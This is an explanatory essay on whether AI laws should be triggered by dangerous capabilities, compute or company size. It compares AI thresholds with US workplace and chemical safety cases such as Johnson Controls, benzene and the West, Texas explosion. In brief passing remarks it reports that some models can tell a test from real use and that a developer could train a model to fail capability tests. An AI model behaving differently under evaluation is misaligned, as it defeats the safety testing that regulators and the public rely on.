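# Whether AI regulation should target dangerous capabilities or categories of developers and users

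## What a rule can be aimed at

A rule meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) can target a capability, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It then applies to everyone who builds or holds a system with that capability. A rule can also target a category of people or firms, such as large developers, foreign customers, or employers who screen job applicants with software. Lawmakers are making this choice often. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by US state lawmakers in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI systems.

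AI systems can write harmful code and find software flaws that criminals can exploit, and underground markets now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A legislature worried about cyberattacks could regulate any AI system that gives substantial help with an attack, whoever made it. This law would cover a three-person start-up with a dangerous model, but someone would first have to find out that the model is dangerous. Alternatively, it could regulate large AI companies, on the reasoning that they build the most capable systems. That law would be easier to apply, because a company knows its own revenue and spending, but it would miss the start-up and bind a large company whose models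 are of no use to a hacker.

### Hazard, risk, trigger and duty

Safety engineers define a hazard as a "potential source of harm". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their AI systems are safe, applies that definition to AI. A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to do something that could cause severe harm, or to help someone do it. Such a capability is a hazard whether or not anyone has misused it, just as a drum of toxic solvent is a hazard even in a locked storeroom.

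Risk is different from hazard. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define it as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. A model that can write working attack code is a serious hazard, but it poses little risk on a disconnected machine that only two researchers can reach. If its owner puts the same model on a public website, the risk grows although the hazard stays the same. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the AI literature uses "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although they have different connotations in the fields they come from.

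A rule's trigger is the fact that makes it apply, and its duty is what it then requires. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that features of a company should decide whether it falls under a law on advanced AI, but they leave open what the law should then require. In their sample wording, the law covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A legislature could combine this spending trigger with a duty that concerns capabilities, such as testing every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. A feature of a single model could also trigger duties that cover everything its developer does, including how it vets new employees.

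A law said to "regulate capabilities" may mention them in its trigger, which determines when the law applies, or only in its requirements. The trigger determines whether a rule is hazard-targeted or group-targeted. A hazard-targeted rule applies wherever a named hazard or capability is present, whoever holds it. A group-targeted rule applies to a class of developers, users or deployments, whether or not each member presents the hazard.

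Group-targeted rules usually depend on a proxy, an easily measured feature that stands in for the hazard, such as revenue or the computing power used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the law uses proxies all the time, so using one is no objection in itself. A proxy should be judged by how well it tracks the hazard. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases without the hazard and under-inclusive when it misses cases with it, and many rules are both.

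### Hazard against group, and hazard against risk

People use the word "hazard" in two separate arguments about regulation. The first, hazard versus group, is about whether a rule should cover everyone who has the dangerous thing or everyone in some class. The second, hazard versus risk, is about how much a regulator must show before restricting something. It comes from chemical law, where some rules restrict a substance for its harmful properties alone and others also consider how much of it people will be exposed to.

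Whether a law should target capabilities or categories of developers and users is a separate question from whether it should regulate hazard or risk. A legislature could ban the release of any model with a certain cyber capability, however good the safeguards. It could instead cover every such model but relax the duties of developers who check their users' identities, so that coverage depends on the hazard and duties depend on the risk. A law that covers only large developers could also take either approach. Calling an AI law "risk-based" therefore reveals little about whom it covers. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), a law review article, describes risk regulation as a transplant with several possible origins and identifies at least four models of it for AI, which differ in how they deal with accountability.

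Unlike lead in a toy, most dangerous capabilities are also useful. A model that can discuss virology in detail could help someone build a weapon or develop a vaccine, as Curl and Rozenshtein observe, depending on who is using it and why. They think harms identifiable without context are rare, and give the production of child sexual abuse material as an example. The more a harm depends on context, the more good uses a rule aimed at the capability itself will obstruct. This gives regulators a reason, separate from ease of measurement, to consider targeting uses or users.

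### The targets available in AI

An AI rule can apply based on what a model can do, how much computation went into it, who made it, what it is used for, or who uses it. That choice determines what has to be measured.

| Target | What might trigger the rule | Who must measure what |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model gives substantial help with cyberattacks | The developer or an outside tester sets the model dangerous tasks |
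| Training compute | Training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations | The developer counts the operations; a data-centre operator may be able to check |
| Company | Spending on AI research passed $1 billion in a year | The company adds up its spending; a regulator can inspect the accounts |
| Use | An employer uses AI to choose whom to hire | The employer works out which of its uses fall under the rule |
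| User | A customer is foreign, or has not passed a background check | The provider finds out who its customers are |

Of the things a rule can target, only capability is itself the hazard. Compute and company size are proxies for it, while uses and users are circumstances that make harm more or less likely. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), thresholds based on computing power, revenue and spending are more common in regulation. The table suggests this is because a company can look up these figures but has to discover a model's capabilities.

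Rules about use can be more precise than rules about models. A platform can forbid political advertisements made with its AI tools without restricting political speech in general. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that somebody must monitor particular uses to enforce such rules, and that the job may fall to businesses that lack the resources or the incentive to do it well. Courts also cannot easily enforce such rules against users who are anonymous or abroad.

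Rules about users address who may obtain a capability, a question that the other targets mostly leave open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes giving different users different levels of access, observes that existing capability and compute thresholds set out what developers must do as models grow more capable, but settle little about user access.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

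A capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform a dangerous task or help a person perform it. In a simple version, a tester gives the model programs with known flaws and counts how many it finds. A harder version lets the model use tools and attempt a whole attack on a practice network. To measure uplift, which is how much the model helps people, testers have two groups attempt the same task, one with the model and one without, and compare the results.

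A model's failure on a dangerous-capability test is often easier to interpret than its success. If a model fails simple versions of a task even when testers try hard to draw out its full ability, its developer has some basis for concluding that the model could not seriously help with the real task. If it succeeds, the danger is possible but unproven, because a real attack may involve steps that the test left out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some developers' evaluations no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk, and that several developers report the same of biological misuse. One weakness of these tests is that some models can tell a test from real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, recommends testing as one layer among several, alongside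 studying likely threats and reporting incidents.

A threshold is a point on a scale above which extra obligations apply. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which use different scales and serve different purposes.

A compute threshold is a number of training operations. A developer can estimate a model's total before training starts, but that total is a weak indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* (2026) also treats compute as only a useful first screen. The European Union's AI Act uses such a filter when it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must then evaluate it, partly to find out what it can do, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

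A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through an attack on a power company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading AI developers, set such levels in their safety policies and promise stronger security and deployment controls for models that reach them. Koessler and colleagues think capability should be the key trigger for extra safeguards because it is a better guide to risk than compute and easier to evaluate than risk itself.

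A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries have had them for decades. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator calls the risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In principle this is the best of the three scales, because it measures what people care about. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues would mainly use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

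Some invented figures show how that would work. Suppose a regulator will accept at most $20 million a year in extra damage from criminals who use a certain model. It expects 200 attempts a year at a certain attack, each success costs $10 million, and the model raises the chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent. The extra damage is then

200 × 0.02 × $10 million = $40 million,

which is twice the limit. To stay within the limit, the model may add no more than one percentage point to the chance of success, and that amount of uplift becomes the capability threshold. Now suppose that identity checks keep the model out of the hands of the people behind half of the attempts. The extra damage falls to $20 million, and the same model is acceptable, although its capability has not changed.

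Koessler and colleagues suspect that companies mostly ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that is, and they warn that this can make thresholds too strict. Their remedy is hard to apply because a regulator would not know the figures used in the example, 200 attempts and a 3 percent chance of success, and modest errors in either would move the threshold a long way. They therefore want risk estimates to inform the decision but not determine it.

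### Matching the threshold to the purpose

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of experts how the state should govern advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to decide what a rule is for, then choose a threshold that fits. If the purpose is to protect start-ups, a developer's head count or revenue is a sensible measure. If it is to discourage misuse of a particular capability, lawmakers should sort developers by how their models perform in tests of that capability. If the concern is large-scale disruption, the number of people who use a model may be the right measure.

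Older laws use several kinds of trigger. US workplace rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs, and head count is a reasonable measure of how well a firm can cope with paperwork. US product law targets the hazard itself by limiting lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can check. The EU's Digital Services Act adds obligations for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues also cite air pollution permits, which US law requires of plants that could emit at least 100 or 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. They group these permits with thresholds based on the cost of training a model. This comparison makes training cost look like a better measure than it is, because tons of pollutant measure a harmful emission directly and training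 cost does not measure danger.

A test result is therefore the natural trigger for the legislature worried about cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues add practical considerations that can change the answer, including timing. Developers can estimate compute before training, but they can evaluate a model only once they have built it and observe its impact only after release. It is hard to require a developer to take care over training data if it learns only after release that the law applied all along. It also matters whether people agree on how to measure the quantity that triggers the rule, and whether outsiders can check it. An outside tester can sometimes reproduce an evaluation, while checking compute may require monitoring the machines. If companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may decide that it does not, as Bommasani and colleagues illustrate with an earlier AI policy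 in New York.

Company size may be a poor trigger for regulation. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build an influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by head count. A size rule could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger avoids this last problem because it counts only spending on developing advanced AI, but it would miss a developer who reaches a dangerous capability for less than that.

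But matching a rule's trigger to its purpose does not always favour targeting capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation's main task, for now, is to learn what the dangers of advanced AI are. A rule triggered only by a known dangerous capability comes too late for that, and might give developers a reason not to look for one. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about how well anyone understands the hazards. A legislature that can name a capability and test for it has a good reason to make it the trigger, while one that fears something it cannot yet describe has a better case for starting with the companies most likely to encounter it.

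### Ten developers and one rule

In a hypothetical industry of ten AI companies, the largest, third largest and seventh largest each have a model that could give serious help with cyberattacks. A law that requires costly safeguards from the four largest companies would cover two of the three dangerous models. It would also burden the second and fourth largest companies needlessly and miss the seventh largest, which it should have covered.

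Moving the size cut-off does not solve the problem, because the larger companies are not always the ones with dangerous models. A law that covers the seven largest companies reaches all three dangerous models but burdens four companies needlessly. Covering only the largest company avoids any needless burden but misses two of the dangerous models.

Separating the trigger from the duty reduces spending on unnecessary safeguards. If safeguards cost a company $20 million a year and a test costs $1 million, the original law makes the second and fourth largest companies spend $40 million between them on safeguards they do not need. If the law instead makes the four largest companies test their models, and requires safeguards only where the test finds the capability, the needless cost falls to the $2 million those two companies spend on tests. The seventh company still escapes, because the law does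 not require it to test its models.

To catch that company, the law must require all ten to test their models. Seven of them then spend $7 million in total to learn that their models are harmless, and all three dangerous models get safeguards, provided that the test is accurate and the regulator knows who the ten companies are. Whether that is worth $5 million more than testing only the four largest depends on how much harm one model without safeguards can do. Curl and Rozenshtein also note that where new firms can enter a market easily, rules that bind only the incumbents may push activity towards less scrupulous providers. In this industry, would-be attackers could turn to the companies that the rules don't cover.

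Real laws do not come with a list of who holds the hazard, so their errors take more work to find. The following questions apply equally to a rule about workplaces, chemicals or AI:

- What triggers the rule? It may be the hazard or a proxy for it, and the title of a law is a poor guide to which.
- Who must act, and what must they do? The party with the duty may not be the one that created the hazard, or the one best placed to deal with it.
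- What does the rule miss? The seventh developer is one kind of gap, and a user whom no court can reach is another.
- Whom does it burden needlessly? A test that finds nothing is a small burden, while a ban on a harmless product or the loss of a job is a large one.
- How do officials keep it up to date? The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, amend its thresholds, while California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure itself as well as the number, because a proxy that tracks the hazard when a law passes may stop doing so.

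## Workplace safety law: removing the hazard or excluding the worker

US employers and officials have tried both kinds of rule on lead. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that sets workplace safety standards, ordered most industries to reduce the lead in their air, which protects everyone who breathes it. In 1982 Johnson Controls, a battery manufacturer, barred fertile women from jobs involving lead. The dispute reached the US Supreme Court, whose opinions describe in detail whom the company's rule covered and how well it matched the danger.

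### Lead and fertile women at Johnson Controls

Lead is a main ingredient of batteries, and a pregnant worker's exposure to it can harm the fetus. Justice Harry Blackmun (1991) recounted in *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* that Johnson Controls at first only warned women. From 1977 it advised women who wanted children against taking jobs involving lead, and had women who applied for those jobs sign a statement that they knew of the risk. It excluded no one, partly because it thought it would be illegal to treat every woman who could have a child as if she would have one.

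Five years later the company excluded them after all. Between 1979 and 1983, eight employees became pregnant with more than 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, apparently the level OSHA considered critical for workers planning a family. The new policy closed a job to women if any worker in that job had exceeded that level in the past year, or if an air sample had contained more than 30 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. It also closed jobs from which a woman might later move into one with lead exposure. The only exception was for women with medical proof that they could not have children.

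This policy excluded workers based on a measurement of lead and the worker's sex. The company therefore already knew which jobs were dangerous, and used that knowledge to decide where women could not work. Mary Craig chose sterilisation to keep her job. Elsie Nason, who was 50 and divorced, lost pay when the company transferred her. Donald Penney, who wanted to become a father, asked for leave to lower the lead in his blood, and the company refused.

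The company did not limit the ban to pregnant women because, according to federal guidance that OSHA (1991) reproduces, it feared that lead would reach a fetus before the woman knew she was pregnant. In an earlier dispute, recorded in OSHRC's *American Cyanamid Company*, both sides had agreed that a woman's blood lead cannot fall immediately when she discovers a pregnancy. A ban limited to pregnant women would therefore have come too late to protect some children.

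Even so, the ban excluded far more women than the danger affected. Blackmun cited national figures showing that about 9 percent of fertile women become pregnant each year, and that the birth rate among blue-collar workers over 30 was about 2 percent. Judge Frank Easterbrook, dissenting in the appeals court, wrote that most of the women who became pregnant would have blood lead below 30 micrograms. Nobody had shown that any of the eight babies born to Johnson Controls workers had birth defects, and only one later had a raised level of lead in its blood.

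The ban also did not address harm through fathers. The workers presented evidence that lead damages the male reproductive system, but the appeals court dismissed the evidence about men's children as speculative. Justice Byron White wrote that the evidence should not be discounted for relying on animal studies, since OSHA used such studies to set its lead rules. The trial judge had found that many experts considered a fetus vulnerable at lead levels too low to affect adults, so men and women may not have posed equal risks. But a policy based on measured lead in the blood could have covered both men and women.

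### Why the Court struck the policy down

All nine justices agreed that the company should not have won in the lower courts. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by sex, and a later amendment extends this to pregnancy. An employer may treat men and women differently only where sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning one reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. Blackmun and four colleagues read this exception narrowly, reasoning that fertility did not affect women's qualification for the job because fertile women could make batteries as well as anyone else.

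Johnson Controls argued that safety justified the policy. Earlier rulings had let employers consider the safety of prisoners when hiring guards, and of passengers when setting rules for flight crews. Blackmun answered that protecting prisoners and passengers was part of those jobs, but protecting children not yet conceived was not part of making batteries. He concluded that parents should make decisions about their future children. Neither the company's good intentions nor the extra cost of employing women justified the policy.

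White and two other justices thought the exception could sometimes cover such a policy, for example if an employer faced heavy damages. Blackmun considered liability unlikely if a company warned women and was not negligent. White thought this would do little to reassure employers, because parents generally cannot give up their children's right to sue. But he agreed that this policy went too far, because it presumed that women of any age were fertile and also barred them from jobs without exposure that could lead to jobs with it.

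The ruling is about discrimination, so it does not establish that rules aimed at a group always control hazards badly. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the evidence about men was irrelevant and that the policy would have been illegal even if every pregnant worker had endangered her child. The facts about whom the policy missed and whom it needlessly excluded are more useful than the legal result for choosing between regulatory targets.

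### The lead standard and the hierarchy of controls

OSHA had rejected excluding women four years before the company adopted that policy. As Blackmun noted, the agency found no basis for keeping women of childbearing age out of the workplace to protect a fetus. It instead required protections for all workers, and expected the combined protections to keep the risk to fetuses and newborns very small.

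The central protection in the 1978 standard is a limit on lead in the air, which OSHA later said was cut from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. The standard requires employers to make sure that no employee's exposure exceeds this limit, and it also sets an "action level" of 30 micrograms averaged over an eight-hour day. Under Michigan's equivalent rules, according to a Michigan State University report, an employer must monitor the air, train workers and offer medical checks, including blood tests, when exposure is between 30 and 50 micrograms. The less expensive duties therefore begin at a lower level of exposure than the more expensive ones.

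The standard also requires employers to meet the limit through engineering and changes in working practices as far as feasible. This follows a principle that safety specialists call the hierarchy of controls, which ranks protective measures from most to least reliable. In a battery factory the five steps would be:

1. **Eliminate** the hazard, by ending the process that uses lead.
2. **Substitute** something less dangerous, such as a battery made without lead.
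3. **Engineer** the workplace to contain the hazard, for example by enclosing machines and extracting dust.
4. **Administer** the work differently, through cleaning routines or shorter shifts near the dust.
5. **Protect the person**, with a respirator or protective clothing.

Measures near the top work even when people are tired or careless. A respirator protects only the worker who wears it properly, while an extractor fan protects everyone in the room. Barring women from the job is closest to an administrative measure, but it does not protect the men who stay.

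Rules aimed at the hazard sometimes remove workers too. Michigan's rules require an employer to move any employee away from lead when that person's blood lead reaches 30 micrograms per decilitre, and bar the employee's return until it falls below 15. Johnson Controls used the same figure, but used it to exclude only women. Under Michigan's rules, Elsie Nason could have kept her job while her own blood lead stayed low, and Donald Penney would have had to stop working around lead if his was high.

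The lead standard covers all occupational exposure except in construction and agriculture, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lead* (2013). The 1978 reform therefore left construction workers under the older limit of 200 micrograms, although lead is just as toxic on a building site. OSHA has also been slow to update the standard. In 2022, 44 years after issuing it, the agency gave early notice of possible changes to the blood-lead level at which workers are removed, according to its *Federal Register* list.

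### When the employer cannot remove the lead

American Cyanamid, a chemical company, had a stronger case for exclusion because it could not make its air safe. Bork (1984), then a federal appeals judge, described its plant at Willow Island, West Virginia, in *Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union v. American Cyanamid Company*. Early in 1978 the company told the plant's roughly thirty female employees that it would exclude women aged 16 to 50 from work with hundreds of chemicals unless they had proof of surgical sterilisation. Only about seven jobs in the plant would remain open to fertile women.

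By September the company had narrowed the policy to lead and to one department, which made pigments. Five women in that department had undergone sterilisation between February and July. Two others had not, and the company moved them to other jobs and reduced their pay after ninety days.

OSHA proposed a $10,000 penalty under the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. It argued that the sterilisation policy was such a hazard. Bork and his colleagues ruled for the company. They held that Congress had in mind hazards such as fumes, explosives and unsafe machinery, and that a personnel policy was different in kind. Otherwise, an employer might be liable for any policy that led employees to harm themselves outside work.

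The American Cyanamid decision conflicts with *Johnson Controls* less than it appears to. It interpreted a safety law rather than Title VII, and American Cyanamid had settled a separate discrimination suit. Scalia, then an appeals judge, sat on the panel that ruled for American Cyanamid, and seven years later he voted against the employer in *Johnson Controls*.

The facts at Willow Island make the choice harder. An administrative judge found that the company could not afford to reduce the department's lead level even to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. OSHA had predicted that at that level about 84 percent of workers' blood-lead readings would exceed 40 micrograms per 100 grams of blood. Protecting a fetus required readings below 30. Even at the new limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre, about 20 percent of readings would exceed 40. An air limit that gives everyone some protection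 may still leave the most vulnerable at risk. The remaining choices were to close the department, accept the danger or move some people out.

### A vaccine rule for large employers

A later OSHA rule relied on a different proxy, the size of the employer. In November 2021 the agency required employers with at least 100 employees to make workers either get vaccinated against COVID-19 or test weekly and wear a mask. The rule covered about 84 million people. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), often called *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court suspended the rule while a lower court considered the challenges, because it found that the challengers would probably win.

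The majority objected mainly that Congress had given OSHA power over occupational hazards, not over public health in general. People catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sporting events, so the majority considered it a risk in many workplaces but an occupational hazard in few. It called the rule a "blunt instrument" because the rule imposed the same requirements on lifeguards as on medics and meatpackers. The rule exempted people who worked only outdoors, but OSHA estimated that the exemption would cover just 9 percent of landscapers and groundskeepers.

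The majority added that OSHA could issue targeted rules for jobs that carried a special danger, such as handling the virus in research or working in particularly crowded or cramped places. A regulator that follows this advice must identify the conditions in which the virus spreads most easily and then cover the workplaces that have them.

Three dissenting justices replied that the rule already targeted the hazard. They argued that the law did not require a danger to be unique to work, and that OSHA had long regulated fire, faulty wiring and unsafe drinking water, which also threaten people elsewhere. The virus spread in shared indoor spaces regardless of industry, and employees had little control over whom they shared those spaces with. OSHA had collected reports of outbreaks in offices, shops and restaurants as well as on assembly lines. The rule exempted people who worked alone, and an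 employer could avoid its specific requirements by showing that its own methods were equally safe. OSHA expected the rule to save more than 6,500 lives in six months.

On this evidence, the dissent answers the complaint about industries well, because a hazard present in most indoor workplaces can justify a broad rule. But it does not defend the 100-employee threshold, which excluded a crowded meatpacking plant with 60 workers and covered a spacious office in a large firm. Head count may indicate which employers can manage a testing programme, but it is a poor measure of how easily the virus spreads in a room. The decision concerns the powers of one agency and does not forbid size thresholds. The majority left it to elected officials to weigh lives against costs.

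### Proving that the hazard matters

A rule aimed at a hazard needs evidence about that hazard, which takes time to collect. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), a dispute over benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA had cut the permitted concentration in air from 10 parts per million to 1. It presumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing substance was safe unless someone proved otherwise, so it chose the lowest level that industry could achieve.

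There was little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. One study of 594 workers found three leukaemia deaths where 0.2 would be normal, but all three workers had probably been exposed to other dangerous chemicals. OSHA had clearer figures for the costs. It expected employers to invest about $266 million in equipment, which would reduce benzene exposure for only about 35,000 workers. The initial cost per protected worker was $82,000 in one part of the oil industry and $1,390 in rubber manufacturing. The rule excluded more than 795,000 petrol station employees, who worked with fuel containing up to 2 percent benzene.

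Stevens concluded that OSHA had not shown that exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk of harm, which it had to do before setting a permanent standard. As a rough guide, he suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a glass of chlorinated water would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour might be. OSHA could rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it did not have to wait for deaths or calculate an exact probability.

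An industry witness had estimated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. If the same people stayed in these jobs for 45 years, this would amount to

2 × (45 ÷ 6) = 15 deaths,

or one for every 2,000 workers. The industry's own upper estimate was therefore much closer to Stevens's example of a significant risk than to his example of a trivial one. OSHA might have met his test if it had developed an estimate of this kind, but it had refused to rely on the witness's figures and argued that no safe level existed.

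Four justices dissented in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Marshall accused the plurality of ignoring the plain meaning of the statute. The old limit stayed in force for years after OSHA's research arm first urged a stricter one in 1976. The Court did not decide whether a standard's benefits must justify its costs. In 1981, it upheld OSHA's cotton dust standard without requiring that comparison.

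### From lead and benzene to AI

None of these rulings concerns AI, so any lesson for AI law rests on analogy. The legal holdings apply poorly to AI law because Title VII protects people from discrimination by sex, while large technology companies have no similar protection against laws that single them out. The cases are more useful as examples of how well or badly a rule can fit the danger it addresses.

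The most important difference is who creates the danger. The women at Johnson Controls were exposed to lead that their employer had brought into the factory, and the company's policy put the burden of avoiding it on them. An AI developer is like the employer because it builds the model that could cause harm. Making developers test their models and add safeguards therefore resembles the lead standard more than the ban on women. A revenue threshold in an AI law is still open to the objection that the owner of the spacious office could make to the vaccine rule.

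A malicious customer can use an AI model to carry out a cyberattack, even though the customer did not create the model's ability to help with one. Excluding such a person is easier to justify than excluding a worker whom the hazard threatens. Excluding a whole nationality or profession would still repeat the company's error if few of its members were dangerous and the provider could check people individually. A record of attempted misuse would then serve as the individual check, as a blood test does for workers, though clever attackers may leave no such record.

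Lead is also much easier to measure than a dangerous capability. An inspector can draw factory air through a filter for a shift, and a laboratory can measure the lead on the filter. A second inspector should get a similar result in the same unit. But two capability evaluations of the same model can produce different results if the testers choose different tasks and tools.

But OSHA's air limit was itself a proxy for lead in the body, and the agency predicted that some workers would have too much lead in their blood even where the air met the limit. An imperfect test can still support a useful rule if regulators know roughly how it goes wrong. For AI, they would need data connecting test scores with success in real attacks.

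Each level of the hierarchy of controls has a rough counterpart in AI. For a model that can help with cyberattacks, elimination might mean removing attack code from its training data, and substitution might mean offering the public a less capable model. Filters that block dangerous requests are engineering controls, and vetting customers is an administrative control. Protecting the person would mean repairing the software of likely victims. The traditional ranking, which puts elimination first and personal protection last, may not hold here, because a repaired flaw protects its owner from every attacker, including one who uses a different model. Eliminating the capability could also deprive defenders of a tool for finding flaws.

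The benzene case suggests that legislators writing any AI law aimed at capabilities would have to decide who must prove what. Researchers could count leukaemia deaths among heavily exposed workers, but OSHA still struggled to show a significant risk at lower levels. An AI regulator would have no deaths to count for a catastrophe that has never happened, so if it had to prove significant risk before requiring anything, it might have to leave a dangerous model alone while it gathered evidence.

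Stevens described two ways to ease this problem. OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below its limit, and use the results to tighten the limit if it was too lax. An AI law could likewise demand less evidence of danger before requiring tests than before requiring safeguards. Stevens also observed that Congress had sometimes made opponents of a rule on a toxic substance prove that the substance was safe. A legislature could place that burden on AI developers, but a small firm with a harmless product may be unable to prove that its model cannot help with an attack.

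## Chemical safety law: lists, quantities and classes of user

The lead and benzene standards each dealt with a single substance. A law against industrial accidents has to deal with thousands, and an agency that had to prove the danger of every chemical at every site would never finish. Regulators therefore list the chemicals of concern in advance and set a threshold quantity for each. Lawmakers could regulate AI in a similar way, by publishing a list of dangerous capabilities with a performance threshold for each. Chemical law has relied on lists for decades, and the accidents and amendments over that time show several ways such a list could fail.

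### A list, a quantity and a set of duties

In December 1984 about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used in making pesticides, escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India, and killed an estimated 2,000 people within a short time. OSHA feared a similar disaster in the United States, and in 1990 Congress ordered it to write a standard to prevent one. OSHA issued the Process Safety Management standard in 1992. The current text, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, lists well over a hundred chemicals with a threshold quantity for each. An employer must comply once a process on its site involves 1,500 pounds of chlorine, 10,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia (a pressurised fertiliser) or 250 pounds of methyl isocyanate, about 1/350 of the amount released at Bhopal.

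Some entries also depend on concentration. Hydrogen peroxide counts only when it makes up at least 52 percent of a solution by weight, so a warehouse full of household disinfectant stays outside the rule. The standard covers highly flammable gases and liquids as a class, without naming each one. A site falls under the rule if it holds at least 10,000 pounds of any such gas or liquid, with exceptions such as fuel for heating the building.

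This trigger closely tracks the hazard. It doesn't depend on a company's headcount or revenue, because 1,500 pounds of chlorine is as toxic in a ten-person workshop as in a large factory. An employer can find out whether the rule applies by weighing what it has, and an inspector can check the result. OSHA treats connected tanks as one process, along with separate tanks that are close enough for a release to involve both, so an employer can't avoid the rule by dividing 12,000 pounds of ammonia between two neighbouring tanks.

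Above the threshold, the employer must study how the process could go wrong. A team that includes at least one employee with experience of the process looks at past incidents, human error, the layout of the site and what would happen if the safety equipment failed. It must update the study at least every five years. The employer must also write operating procedures, train workers, test equipment and review changes to the process before making them. If an incident caused or could have caused a catastrophic release, the employer must start investigating within 48 hours. The standard mostly leaves engineering choices to the employer, who must follow accepted good practice.

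A company can avoid all these duties by keeping less of the chemical. OSHA's guidance recommends this to small businesses. They can order smaller shipments or store the chemical in places far enough apart that a release in one cannot cause a release in another. This kind of avoidance is welcome because a site with 9,000 pounds of ammonia is less dangerous than one with 12,000.

An AI law would also need a threshold that developers can stay below only by making less dangerous models. A capability threshold has this property, unless a developer has only taught its model to do badly on the test. A compute threshold may not, because a developer can stay below it by training more efficiently and may end up with a model that is just as dangerous.

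### The explosion at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which sold farm supplies in the small town of West, Texas. About twenty minutes after the first reports, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the explosion killed twelve emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings outside the site. The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules.

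The company had 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate in its fertiliser building and another 100 tons in a railcar. None of this triggered the Process Safety Management standard, because ammonium nitrate was not on the standard's list. OSHA had chosen reactive chemicals for the list by selecting those rated 3 or 4 on a scale of 0 to 4 by the National Fire Protection Association, a US standards body. Ammonium nitrate was rated 3 and so met this criterion, but OSHA left it off. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s, but gave up because it lacked resources and had other priorities.

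Anhydrous ammonia was on the list, and West had 34,000 pounds of it, more than three times the threshold. However, the standard exempts "retail facilities", which it does not define. When OSHA issued the standard, it gave a petrol station as an example and described goods sold in small packages. OSHA's later letters exempted any site that earned more than half its income from direct sales to end users. West sold mostly to farmers, so it qualified for the exemption.

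The exemption excused a category of business from a rule that targeted hazards, although ammonia is just as toxic when a retailer owns it. It also made the first mistake harder to correct, because West would still have been exempt even if OSHA had added ammonium nitrate to the list.

It is uncertain whether the standard would have prevented the explosion. The Board suggests that a study of the ammonia tanks might have drawn attention to the ammonium nitrate nearby, and then to the risk of it exploding. But a similar Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, the Risk Management Program, did apply to West's ammonia. In its 2011 hazard review under that rule, the company identified toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes, but not fire or explosion. Another study of the same ammonia, done under the standard, might have missed them too.

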